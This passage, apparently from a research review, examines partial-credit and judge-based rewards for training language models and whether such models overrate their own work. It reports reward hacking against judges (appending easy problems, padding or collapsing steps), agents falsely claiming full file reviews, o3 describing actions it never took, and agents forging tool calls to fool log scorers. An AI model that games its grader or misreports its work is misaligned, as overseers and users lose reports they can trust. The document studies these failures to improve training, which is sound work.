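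Scoring each solution by its lowest step score gives the wrong solution 0.05 and the correct one 0.70, which is the right order. Extra sound steps cannot make up for the error. However, a single sound step wrongly scored low gives a correct solution a low score, and longer solutions have more steps where this can happen.

**Change in the chance of success.** Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, define this chance as the probability that a particular model, continuing from a partial solution, eventually gives a correct answer. Paying for the change gives the first two steps credit and puts nearly all the blame on the third. The changes add up to −0.50, the final outcome minus the starting chance, so steps that leave the chance where it was earn nothing. (Potential-based shaping relies on the same cancellation.)

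A developer can estimate how a step changes the policy's chance of reaching the right answer by having the policy finish the solution several times from just before the step and from just after it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* used this method to check whether a judge model had found real errors in 800 failed solutions. The policy reached the right answer in 13.3 percent of attempts from just before the flagged step and 6.9 percent from just after it. For a randomly chosen step, the rates were 9.1 percent before and 9.7 percent after.

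The test used four completions on each side of the step, which is enough to estimate an average over hundreds of solutions but too few to set the reward for a single solution. At a true success rate of 13.3 percent, all four completions fail more than half the time. When the policy never succeeds from any point, every estimate is 0, as Prakash and Buvanesh found on their graph-search task.

### Earning step credit without solving more problems

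Rahman and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter judge, without human labels or an answer key, to check a maths solution step by step and then give a yes-or-no verdict on the answer. Another model checked each solution 16 times independently, and a majority vote decided whether each step was correct. They then used the judge as the reward for a seven-billion-parameter policy, which learned three ways to exploit the judge.

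**Appending another problem.** The simplest reward was the judge's final verdict, 1 or 0. The policy learned to attempt the given problem and then add an unrelated problem it could solve. The judge evaluated the added problem and gave full marks. With judges that checked the steps of a solution, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. A judge that gave only a verdict worked until about training step 400 and then failed abruptly.

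The remedy was a format rule that gave a solution no reward unless it contained exactly one marked answer and no text after it. With this rule, the policy averaged 47.4 percent on six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.9 percent after training on the answer key and 34.5 percent before either kind of training. One plausible reason for the lead is that the judge can reject a right answer reached by faulty reasoning, while an answer key accepts it.

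The judge examined every step, but the reward was still 1 or 0, so that result was not a success of partial credit. The other two exploits appeared when the researchers used the step marks in the reward.

**Adding steps.** One reward gave 60 percent of its weight to the verdict and 40 percent to the share of steps marked correct. The policy began to split simple arithmetic into many small steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270. If each version has one step marked wrong, the longer one earns about 0.01 more. When every solution in a group gets the same verdict, their rewards differ only in the share of correct steps, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges these small differences. This reward gave the lowest accuracy of the four the researchers compared.

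**Collapsing to one step.** Another reward divided each step's credit by the number of steps in the solution, then compared it with the average over all steps in the group. Suppose all 16 solutions to a problem are correct, 15 of them in ten steps and one in a single step. Each of the 150 steps in the longer solutions receives 0.1 and the single step receives 1. The average is 0.106, so the 150 steps are below average even though they are correct. After normalization and adding up, the step part of the advantage is about −0.8 at the start of a ten-step solution and +12 for the one-step solution. The policy learned to put the whole solution into one step.

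Rahman and colleagues trace both of these exploits to rewards without a penalty on the number of steps. The reward that led to the highest accuracy used the step marks as a filter. In a solution with a positive advantage, training reinforced only the steps marked correct, and in one with a negative advantage, it discouraged only the steps marked wrong. Accuracy averaged 44.0 percent on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1 percent when the reward used only the verdict. Two of those benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so the difference is weak evidence at best. The filter also failed without a step penalty. Solutions kept getting longer, and the judge found few of the errors in long ones.

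The majority vote that produced good labels for the judge also failed when used directly as a reward. When the researchers rewarded the policy for agreeing with the most common of its own 16 answers, its accuracy stayed close to that of the answer-key run for about 150 steps and then collapsed, because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

### Sound steps in failed solutions

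A solution with one wrong step can still contain many correct steps. Agrawal and colleagues found that 73.1 percent of the steps in the PRM800K dataset are correct, but only 14.2 percent of the full solutions are. They argue that a model trained to label these steps one at a time learns to favour the label "correct".

The models they examined fit that account. On PRMBench, a test of step-by-step judgment, a widely used seven-billion-parameter process reward model from the Qwen family accepted 69.3 percent of the wrong steps but rejected only 4.3 percent of the correct ones. GenPRM-7B leaned the other way, accepting 26 percent of the wrong steps and rejecting nearly half of the correct ones.

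Their remedy, PRISM, trains the model on comparisons. Each comparison has the same partial solution followed by either a correct or an incorrect next step, and the training loss is

−log σ(score of the correct step − score of the incorrect step),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is large when the wrong step scores higher or the two nearly tie. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 such pairs. The researchers made more by taking a later step from the same solution and presenting it too early, for example stating the roots of an equation before simplifying it. That step may be true, but it doesn't follow yet. This brought the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels, and training moved from easy pairs to hard ones.

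PRISM lowered the share of wrong steps accepted from 69.3 to 47.1 percent but raised the share of correct steps rejected from 4.3 to 12.7 percent. The comparisons seem to matter more than the extra data, because the usual one-at-a-time training on an enlarged dataset still left 67.0 percent of wrong steps accepted.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how the reward combines the steps. The next table applies these error rates to whole solutions, assuming the mistakes are independent.

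| | Before PRISM | After PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate of correct steps minus that of wrong steps | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Five steps, all accepted: correct solution / one error | 80% / 58% | 51% / 27% |
| Twenty steps, all accepted: correct solution / one error | 42% / 30% | 7% / 4% |

When the reward averages over steps, PRISM makes the difference between a right and a wrong step about 50% larger. When the reward requires every step to pass, PRISM barely increases that difference on five-step solutions and removes most of it on twenty-step ones. A looser cut-off would reduce this loss, so developers should choose the cut-off based on how long the policy's solutions are.

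Agrawal and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with each scorer as the reward. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was 42.5 percent with PRISM and 31.2 percent with the other scorer. On MATH-500 it was 15.8 against 14.2 percent. PRISM gave slightly lower accuracy on two harder benchmarks (5.9 against 6.3 percent and 4.0 against 5.0 percent). Both scorers are process reward models, so the comparison doesn't test whether either is a better reward than checking answers against a key.

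### Judges that are too generous on hard problems

Even a judge that ranks answers well can give probabilities that are too high. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, researchers at FuturixAI trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with a judge their company had built. The judge gave a probability that the final answer was correct, and the researchers had adjusted its probabilities to match the success rate on a mixed set of maths answers. After training on an ordinary range of problems, the policy scored 76.8 percent on MATH-500, about the same as the 76.9 percent from training on the answer key.

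They then trained on 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed. Here the judge's average probability was 0.28, although only 17 percent of the answers were correct. The reward also included credit for steps:

reward = r + (1 − r) × 0.5 × progress,

where r is the judge's probability and progress is the expected share of steps before the first error.

Wrong answers earned 0.41 on average under this formula. If their progress scores averaged about 0.5, as they did when the researchers scored failed attempts separately, roughly half of the 0.41 came from step credit and the other half from the judge giving them some chance of being right.

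If the judge scored every answer too high by the same amount, the excess would cancel out when the trainer computed advantages. But correct answers earned only 0.73 on average, 0.32 more than wrong answers, whereas the answer key's gap was 1. Because this trainer did not divide by the standard deviation, the smaller gap made updates about a third as large. The judge also gave more than a third of the correct answers a probability below 0.5, although its scores were too high on average.

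| Reward on the hard problems | MATH-500 | Its hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 72.2% | 44.8% |
| Judge, with step credit | 74.1% | 48.9% |
| Answer key | 75.3% | 50.6% |
| Answer key, with step credit for wrong answers | 75.7% | 52.1% |

The last row is the most useful for a developer who has an answer key. In that run, a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one earned at most 0.5, depending on how much progress it made. Between 42 and 51 percent of the groups contained no correct answer, so step credit gave the trainer something to learn from in nearly half of its groups. Yet the model scored only 0.4 points higher than one trained with the answer key alone. Each reward was used in only one run, and testing the same trained model twice gave scores that differed by almost a full point, so the bottom three rows are hard to tell apart.

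The researchers propose readjusting the judge with about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. They tested a similar readjustment on programming answers. With the original adjustment from maths, the average gap between the judge's probabilities and the actual success rate was 0.142, and a hundred programming labels reduced it to 0.090. This kind of readjustment keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't help when the judge scores a wrong answer above a right one. Programming answers that scored above 0.9 were right only 74 percent of the time. The judge read the code without running it, and where tests exist, running them gives a better reward.

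Park and colleagues found that process reward models, which score partial solutions, also overestimate the chance of success. The problem was worst when a weak model was writing the solution and when problems were unfamiliar and difficult. Part of the cause is that the score ignores which model will finish the solution, though a strong model may reach the right answer from a partial solution that a weak one cannot complete correctly.

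They correct this by having the actual policy complete many partial solutions, recording how often it succeeds, and retraining the scorer's last layer on those rates. The retrained scorer also gives a cautious lower estimate. They use it to decide how many solutions to sample, where a wrong probability leads directly to sampling too few or too many. If the scorer gives a probability of 0.5, five samples should be enough for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. If the true probability is 0.2, five samples give only a 67 percent chance, and reaching 95 percent takes 14.

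### Keeping the grader inside bands

When a task has an answer checker, a developer can use a learned grader to rank answers without letting it overrule the checker. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called HERO. The checker sorts the answers in a group into right and wrong. The grader, a reward model trained to score the quality of maths answers, then ranks them within each class. HERO rescales the grader's scores so that wrong answers fall between −α and α and right answers between 1 − β and 1 + β.

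When both widths are 0.05, the worst right answer earns 0.95 and the best wrong answer earns 0.05. The bands do not overlap as long as α + β is less than 1.

Narrow bands also keep a reliable but always wrong strategy from scoring highest. Such a strategy scores at most 0.05, while one that succeeds on a share s of its attempts scores at least 0.95s − 0.05(1 − s), or s − 0.05. So any strategy with a success rate above 10 percent outscores every strategy that never succeeds.

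The reward model can also reduce the effect of the checker's mistakes. Tao and colleagues compared the two on 750 answers to problems whose solutions are hard to check by rule. The checker accepted no wrong answers but missed nearly a third of the right ones. The reward model, with a lenient cut-off, recognized 91.7 percent of the right answers but accepted 46.4 percent of the wrong ones. Under HERO, a right answer that the checker misses gets a score in the lower band, though probably near the top of it.

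The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems of each kind. The table gives average accuracy in percent. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2 on the tests that are easy to check and 47.1 on the others.

| Training problems | Test problems | Checker only | Reward model only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 58.3 | 56.4 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 57.1 | 54.6 | 66.3 |
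| Hard to check | Easy to check | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 54.2 | 53.7 | 56.5 |
| Half of each | Easy to check | 56.1 | 55.1 | 58.8 |
| Half of each | Hard to check | 58.9 | 54.0 | 64.1 |

(The two scores of 55.1 for the reward model are also identical on each of the four benchmarks behind them, which suggests a copying error in one row.)

HERO had the best average in all six comparisons, and did the same with a second model, where it led by 2.0 to 5.6 points. Its gains were smallest on hard-to-check training problems, where the checker was least reliable and HERO beat the reward model alone by only 1.7 and 2.8 points. The method therefore still depends on a checker that works most of the time.

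Grading the wrong answers raised accuracy more than grading the right ones. On HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard-to-check test sets, accuracy was 62.2 percent without grading inside the bands, 65.2 percent when only right answers were graded, 68.4 percent when only wrong answers were graded, and 73.2 percent with both. This is some of the best evidence that partial credit for wrong answers can help when it stays small. Widening the bands from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered accuracy from 73.2 to 68.6 percent. A width of 0.1 worked best on the mixed training set, where more groups had only right or only wrong answers.

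Bands keep wrong answers below right ones in mixed groups, but they don't stop the policy from settling on the most convincing wrong answer when a group has no right ones. Suppose the checker rejects all four answers in a group and the reward model scores them 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3. HERO stretches these scores to fill the band from −0.05 to 0.05. If the trainer then divides by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, the best wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.34. A narrower or wider band would give the same advantage, because the division cancels out the width.

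HERO also multiplies all of a problem's rewards by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. Tao and colleagues report gains of 1.2 and 3.8 points from this step. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would cancel the factor, so a developer using it has to apply the factor to the advantages instead.

### Near-miss answers

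Sometimes a wrong final answer seems to deserve partial credit. Clay and colleagues tested this on one competition problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation describes two straight lines, which contain 67 and 51 such pairs. Both lines pass through (0, 0), so the correct total is 117, and counting that pair twice gives 118.

Their reward gave 1 for the answer 117 and 0.6 for 118. For any other answer, a judge model checked for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The amounts rise to encourage the policy to continue past the easy steps. The reward subtracted 0.3 from repetitive attempts that did not reach the right answer, to stop the policy from collecting credit by repeating itself. It also subtracted 0.5 when the answer was not in the required format, but the total never fell below 0.

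Before training, the model solved the problem in 3.9 percent of 128 attempts. A binary reward raised this to 10.2 percent and the partial-credit reward to 92.2 percent. However, the researchers trained and tested on the same problem, with milestones written for it. They did not test the 0.6 or the penalty for repetition separately, so either one may have been unnecessary.

In another run, Clay and colleagues first trained a copy of the model to avoid the correct solution, then applied the same partial-credit reward. The average reward climbed to about 0.6 while the success rate stayed at zero. They conclude that the model had relearned the intermediate steps, but a model that answered 118 every time would also get exactly 0.6. The average reward can't distinguish these two explanations, but a count of the model's final answers would.

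Partial credit for 118 makes sense because the researchers knew which mistake produces it. Numerical distance alone is a poor guide to how much of the method is right. A solver who finds both lines but counts only the pairs with positive x gets 58, about half the correct answer of 117, but only has to double that number and add the origin to finish. A blind guess of 120 uses no method, but a reward based on distance would reinforce it because it is much closer to 117.

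Rewarding closeness can also leave a model too little to gain from correcting its last error. In the film-quotation experiment, the target had 68 characters, so a version with one wrong character earned about 0.985 out of 1 under the edit-distance reward. Partial credit still helped a model that almost never produced the quotation at first. It reached 48.8 percent exact matches with partial credit, compared with 10.0 percent under a binary reward. The binary reward produced more exact matches in a copy of the model that the researchers had already taught the quotation.

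Both results support giving well below full credit for mistakes that a developer can name and that leave most of the method intact. Listing such mistakes for thousands of problems is rarely practical. Points on a reference solution, as in progressive point matching, are easier to produce at that scale.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a judge model applies to every output. It suits tasks where no checker exists. In Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, the task was to rewrite a user's question as a search query. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into four criteria. A judge model scored each criterion 0, 1 or 2.

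| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keeps the meaning of the question | 0.35 |
| Names the people, places and dates that matter | 0.25 |
| Adds specific terms that narrow the search | 0.25 |
| Is a single clean query | 0.15 |

Adding weighted scores lets strength on some criteria make up for failure on others. A tidy, specific query that uses the right names but answers the wrong question scores 0 on meaning and full marks on the other three criteria, for a total of 0.65. It therefore ranks above a query that is mediocre on all four, which scores 0.50. A developer can avoid this ranking by giving no credit unless the essential criterion is met, like the gate that withholds credit for code that breaks old tests.

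Bansal and colleagues protected against it differently. They combined the rubric with a measure of whether the query found passages containing the answer, and gave that measure 55 to 85 percent of the weight. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 79,000 questions and counted how often a passage with the answer appeared in the top three results.

| Method | Answer in top three | Groups with differing rewards |
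|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.9% | – |
| Rewriting without training | 67.9% | – |
| Binary reward | 68.0% | 6.5% |
| Stepped retrieval reward | 68.5% | 17.5% |
| Graded retrieval reward | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Graded retrieval reward and rubric | 73.6–74.0% | 43.9–44.6% |

The comparison between the binary and graded rewards is not a fair test. When all the rewards in a group were identical, the trainer replaced the group with new samples under the graded rewards but kept it under the binary reward. The researchers did this deliberately, because resampling would have hidden the stall they wanted to show. As a result, part of the 6-point difference may come from resampling, and a binary run with resampling would show how much.

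The last column does not have this problem because the researchers measured it on the untrained model. However, they also report that 18.3 percent of groups contained only failures under a binary reward. If that figure and the one in the last column describe similar groups, about three quarters of groups contained only successes. In that case, the binary reward lacked signal mainly because the questions were too easy to pass, and harder questions or a stricter definition of success could have helped without partial credit.

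The effect of the rubric itself is clearer, because the runs with and without it both used resampling. Adding the rubric to the graded retrieval reward raised the success rate by about 2 points, and its weight made little difference. Groups with differing rewards give the trainer something to learn from, and the graded retrieval reward alone produced far more of them than the binary reward did. It still did no better than leaving the question unchanged, which suggests that whether the trainer learns anything useful depends on the criteria being rewarded.

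The rubric also made the policy less dependent on the exact retrieval target. Without the rubric, a policy trained for the top ten results and tested on the top three had a success rate 3.0 points lower than one trained for the top three. With the rubric, the drop was at most 0.4 points.

Bansal and colleagues checked the gain independently of the training reward by having two other models, neither given the rubric, grade the final answers produced from the search results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average grade was 0.743 without the rubric and about 0.755 with it. The gain is small, but it appeared with both graders at every rubric weight.

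## Do models trained this way overrate their own work?

The largest studies of self-assessment tested finished models from AI companies, and they leave little doubt that overrating is common. None of them varied the training reward, so they can't show where the problem comes from.

### Forecasts that hardly separate success from failure

Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22 percent of tasks in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, but predicted a success rate of 77 percent. The prediction came from a second agent that reviewed the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). The table shows this prediction alongside the other estimates. All figures are averages in percent.

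| When the agent gave its estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70 | 99 | 64 |
| A quarter of the way through | 67 | 87 | 58 |
| Halfway | 63 | 80 | 37 |
| Three quarters of the way | 47 | 67 | 17 |
| After, reviewing the patch | 73 | 77 | 61 |
| After, with instructions to look for bugs | 61 | 62 | 47 |
| Actual success rate | 35 | 22 | 27 |

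The estimates fell as the work went on for successful and unsuccessful attempts alike, and the averages for the two groups stayed within five points of each other, so the decline doesn't show growing realism. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell slightly more on attempts that went on to succeed (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points).

The jump in confidence at the end probably comes from a change in what the agent could see. An agent judging an unfinished run saw the false starts, while one judging the finished patch saw the task and the changed code. In one case, an agent estimated a 45 percent chance of success before the work began, because the exact name of a browser setting would be hard to know without looking it up. An agent that saw the finished patch, which looked plausible, estimated 82 percent, but the patch failed.

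A useful forecast is higher for successes than for failures. Given one successful and one failed attempt picked at random, guessing would rate the success higher half the time. The reviewing agents did so 58 percent of the time for GPT-5.2-Codex, 55 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 51 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Estimates made before the work did slightly better, but 100 tasks are too few to confirm the difference.

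Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates dropped by the same amount on good and bad patches, so the instruction didn't make it better at telling them apart. The other two models' estimates dropped more on bad patches, though again the sample was too small to be sure.

The models overrated each other's patches as well as their own, so favouritism doesn't explain the results. On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average confidence of 74 percent and Gemini's 51 percent, but Gemini gave its own patches 72 percent and GPT-5.2-Codex's 91 percent. At least part of the problem is therefore that the models too readily accept any plausible patch, whoever wrote it.

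### Reviews that skipped files

A wrong forecast can be an honest mistake. Smyth and colleagues looked for claims that an agent's own record contradicts. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five review jobs, three on code and two on documents, each with 100 to 519 files. In one job, the agent must decide whether a payments service is ready for release, and in another it must check a collection of mathematical proofs. Each folder is small enough for every model to take in at once, so an agent could have read all of it. In the instructions, the researchers also asked the agent to describe the scope of its review.

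The researchers ran 12 models 20 times on each job. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code jobs, which left 1,140 runs. In 774 of them (67.9 percent), the agent left at least one file entirely unread.

| What the agent reported after an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

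Counting the first two rows as misleading gives an overall rate of 80.4 percent, with individual models ranging from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6's rate came mostly from silence. It claimed a complete review in only 10 percent of its incomplete runs, but said nothing about the gap in another 66 percent.

The false claims concealed missed defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted one to four defects in each folder, such as a backup job that reports success while failing. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4 percent missed by agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8 percent, but their readers knew to look again. These rates combine jobs of unequal difficulty, so the 1.8-fold difference may partly reflect which jobs the agents left unfinished.

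In a second experiment, models completed more reviews when required to divide the work, but they were no more honest about the reviews they left incomplete. The researchers either required six of the models to use subagents (copies that each take part of a job) or forbade it. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, which lowered the share of all runs with a misleading report from 46 to about 31 percent. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share with a misleading report rose from 81 to 94 percent.

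Some of the false statements look more like poor checking than exaggeration. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof, in the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step correctly without noting the change, then wrote that it had checked every line. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognized a familiar argument and stopped checking what was on the page.

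The 67.9 percent figure does not measure how often the behaviour occurs in everyday use. The researchers made the folders large and scattered the evidence because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus.

### Counting preparation as progress

Partial credit rewards how much of a task is complete, and *EmbodiedMonitor* comes closest to testing how well models estimate this, because it compares their estimates with the actual degree of completion. Eight models each attempted 100 tasks in simulated rooms. A task such as "put the key on the table" consists of requirements that the simulator can check. Before choosing each action, the model listed the requirements it judged it had met so far. The simulator sometimes interfered, for example by making the model drop what it was holding.

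Early in a run, most requirements are unmet, and an agent that reports no progress is usually right. In the last third, when some requirements are met and others aren't, all eight models overestimated their progress by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points.

Agents falsely reported progress for a few recurring reasons. Some counted turning around or opening a cupboard to search, although neither met a requirement. Some counted a condition that was already met before they acted. Others acted on the wrong object. One agent that had to wash its face and eat bread ate an eggplant and was 96 percent confident that this was progress. Another dropped its bread, noticed that its hand was empty and concluded that it had finished eating, although the bread was still in view on the floor.

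These mistakes affected the agents' forecasts of the final result. When an agent wrongly reported progress and revised its forecast at the same time, the predicted completion rose by 30.6 points on average, and the forecast's accuracy fell by 27.3 points.

Unlike the patch reviewers, most of these agents tended to be more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. When a correct judgment of progress was paired at random with an incorrect one, seven of the eight models had given the correct one higher confidence in 71 to 93 percent of pairs. The simulator gave the agents direct evidence of the state of the task after every action, which a reader of untested code does not have.

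Models behave similarly on research tasks. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) asked an agent built on GPT-5 to improve on published methods in five areas of AI. The agent beat the baselines it was given in one of 15 runs, and one of its recurring failures was overconfidence in weak hypotheses.

### Binary rewards raise confidence too

If partial credit were the main cause of overconfidence, models trained with a binary reward should not be overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems using GRPO and a binary reward. They measured the model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its output tokens and by the confidence it stated when asked.

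The main measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger bins more weight. A second measure counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. The table gives averages over five maths benchmarks.

| | Token probability, before | After | Stated confidence, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
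| Calibration error | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Overconfidence error | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| Correct answer gets the higher confidence | 80% | 75% | 61% | 53% |

The paper's main evidence that a binary reward makes models overconfident is a rise in error from 0.312 to 0.362, but the error rose only when measured from token probabilities. It fell when measured from stated confidence. The paper's text gives 0.312 and 0.362 as results for a single benchmark, AIME 2024, while its table lists them as the average of all five.

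By the paper's formula, the overconfidence error is one part of the calibration error and can't be larger, yet the paper reports 0.362 for overconfidence and 0.248 for calibration. The researchers may have averaged over the overconfident answers alone. If so, the overconfident answers became more overconfident, while the calibration error across all answers fell.

Stated confidence rose. If it exceeded accuracy throughout, the figures imply that it averaged about 90 percent before training and 95 percent afterwards. Accuracy rose more, by 11 points, so the gap between them shrank. The last row, which matters most to users, shows that after training the model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. This measure fell on all five benchmarks.

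Ma and colleagues explain the sharper token probabilities with a short proof. Under a binary reward, a policy that always gives one particular correct output earns the maximum, so training can push the probability of that output towards 1. It doesn't have to, because a policy that spreads its probability over several correct outputs earns just as much. The same argument holds with partial credit, since only full success earns the maximum.

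Another sign of rising confidence is that models stop declining to answer. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted the factual questions that models left unanswered.

| Model family | Original model | After supervised training on reasoning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
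| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek | 480 | – | 81 |

In the two Qwen families, nearly all of the change was already present in the supervised models, which were trained to copy worked reasoning. Reinforcement learning can't have caused much of it there, although the copied reasoning came from a model trained that way. Accuracy did not improve on questions that all versions attempted, so most of the new answers came without any gain in knowledge. In the DeepSeek family, the model trained with reinforcement learning was more accurate and better calibrated than the original, with a calibration error of 0.317 compared with 0.496.

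A model trained without partial credit can therefore still become more confident and worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Whether partial credit adds to the problem is an open question, but there are three plausible ways it could.

### Confidence that follows the expected reward

Suppose that a model learns during training roughly how much reward its attempts earn, and draws on this when someone asks for its chance of success. Under a binary reward this would do no harm, because the average reward is the chance of success. Under a pass-rate reward the average is

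p + (1 − p)m,

where p is the chance of full success and m is the average share of tests that failed attempts pass. The model would overstate its chance of success by (1 − p)m.

With p = 0.22 and m = 0.70, the stated confidence would be 77 percent, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. This match is weak evidence at best, because some value of m can reproduce almost any degree of overconfidence. Still, 0.70 is plausible, since Mehta and colleagues found 86 percent for the median failed attempt on DeepSWE.

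Other results count against this explanation. Gemini was no more confident in its successful patches than in its failed ones. If its confidence had followed each patch's pass rate, it would have been more confident in the successful patches, because they pass every test. The model might have learned only its average reward over all tasks, but then its confidence would carry no information about any particular attempt.

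The results from *EmbodiedMonitor* are harder to reconcile with the idea that a model confuses partial completion with success. A model making that mistake should still judge accurately how much it has completed. The eight models listed the requirements they had met one by one and still overestimated their progress.

GRPO calculates the average reward from each group, so it also doesn't directly train the policy to predict that average. A policy could still learn about it indirectly. Researchers could test this by asking models trained with different rewards to predict both their pass rate and their chance of full success.

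### Reports that earn reward

Under the second explanation, the model may judge its work accurately but overstate its success because its report is part of what the trainer scores. A grader that reads only the final message can't distinguish finished work from a convincing but false claim that the work is finished.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an earlier model, o3, sometimes described actions it had not taken or said it had completed tasks that it hadn't. OpenAI explains that reinforcement learning can teach models to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, even when their own reasoning shows uncertainty, because successful attempts earn a high reward. It adds that some deception may come from the text that models learn from before reinforcement learning. The card reports no experiment that traces o3's false claims to its graders, so the explanation rests on OpenAI's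 informed judgment.

OpenAI's remedy indirectly supports this. The company gave its next reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The table shows the share of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
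| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

The two models differ in many ways besides this reward, so the table can't show how much of the drop the reward caused. The improvement may also be narrow. GPT-5.6, a later generation, gave misleading reports in 93.6 percent of its incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. Those reviews were long but possible to complete, whereas the training tasks OpenAI describes contained an obstacle.

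If a task is impossible, OpenAI's remedy rewards the model for honestly admitting it, even though the admission falls short of what the user asked for. In that sense, the remedy is itself a kind of partial credit. Which behavior a developer rewards seems to matter more than whether the reward has intermediate values.

Models also appear to take grading into account. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how their tasks were rewarded or overseen as some reinforcement learning runs progressed. Smyth and colleagues cite a more extreme case from an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models. Agents that expected a scorer to inspect their logs experimented with tampering, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs contained clear signs of forged tool calls.

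Ryan Greenblatt made the broadest version of this argument in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He had used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 mainly on long, difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. The models often skipped the harder parts, then declared the task finished and gave a long list of what they had done. He calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and mainly blames how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in reinforcement learning. He guesses that models earned more reward for leaving out a part that might visibly fail, without mentioning it, than for trying it and failing.

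When Greenblatt asked a model directly whether it had completed all its instructions, it usually answered right away that it hadn't. A model that overestimated its success would have said yes, so this suggests that the model could tell what was missing but left it out of its report. That explanation fits skipped work, which an agent can find in its own record. It fits less well with the broken patches in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, where the models were wrong even when asked directly.

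Critics of the essay mostly agree that the behaviour occurs but dispute what it means. One reply is that the models are following habits from training and have no plan to deceive, since they generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt largely agrees and attributes the behaviour to a mix of learned drives and motivated reasoning. The distinction matters little to a developer choosing a reward, because the same faulty grading could produce either the habits or a plan to deceive.

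The other main objection is that a model may be unable to do or judge the hardest work. This would call for a different remedy, since rewarding honest reports doesn't help a model judge work that is beyond its ability. Greenblatt concedes that he often couldn't tell whether inability was the cause. His evidence is also personal experience with one company's models, on tasks he considers unusually likely to bring out the problem. He gave a 70 percent chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on work like his, but expected it to persist where even experts struggle to check the results.

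None of this depends on partial credit, though partial credit could change which exaggerations are rewarded. Suppose an agent has finished six of ten parts of a job. A grader gives its report 0.6 if it lists the missing parts, 0.8 if it leaves them out, and 0.95 if it claims to have finished everything. If the reward is the score itself, leaving out the missing parts increases the reward, and claiming to have finished increases it further. If the trainer instead gives a reward of 1 for scores of at least 0.9 and 0 otherwise, leaving out the missing parts makes no difference, but claiming to have finished gets the full reward.

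A binary reward therefore still teaches a model to overclaim if the grader is easily fooled, perhaps more boldly than partial credit does. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, the policy that added an easy problem to its answer was exploiting a judge that gave only 1 or 0. Under either reward, a grader removes the advantage of overclaiming if it can see the agent's actions and checks the agent's claims against them.

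### Half-right work with a claim of success attached

The third explanation applies even when the reward depends only on tests, not on the model's report about its work. If partial credit keeps a model writing half-right programs, and the model claims success when it submits them, the single final reward reinforces both the programs and the claims.

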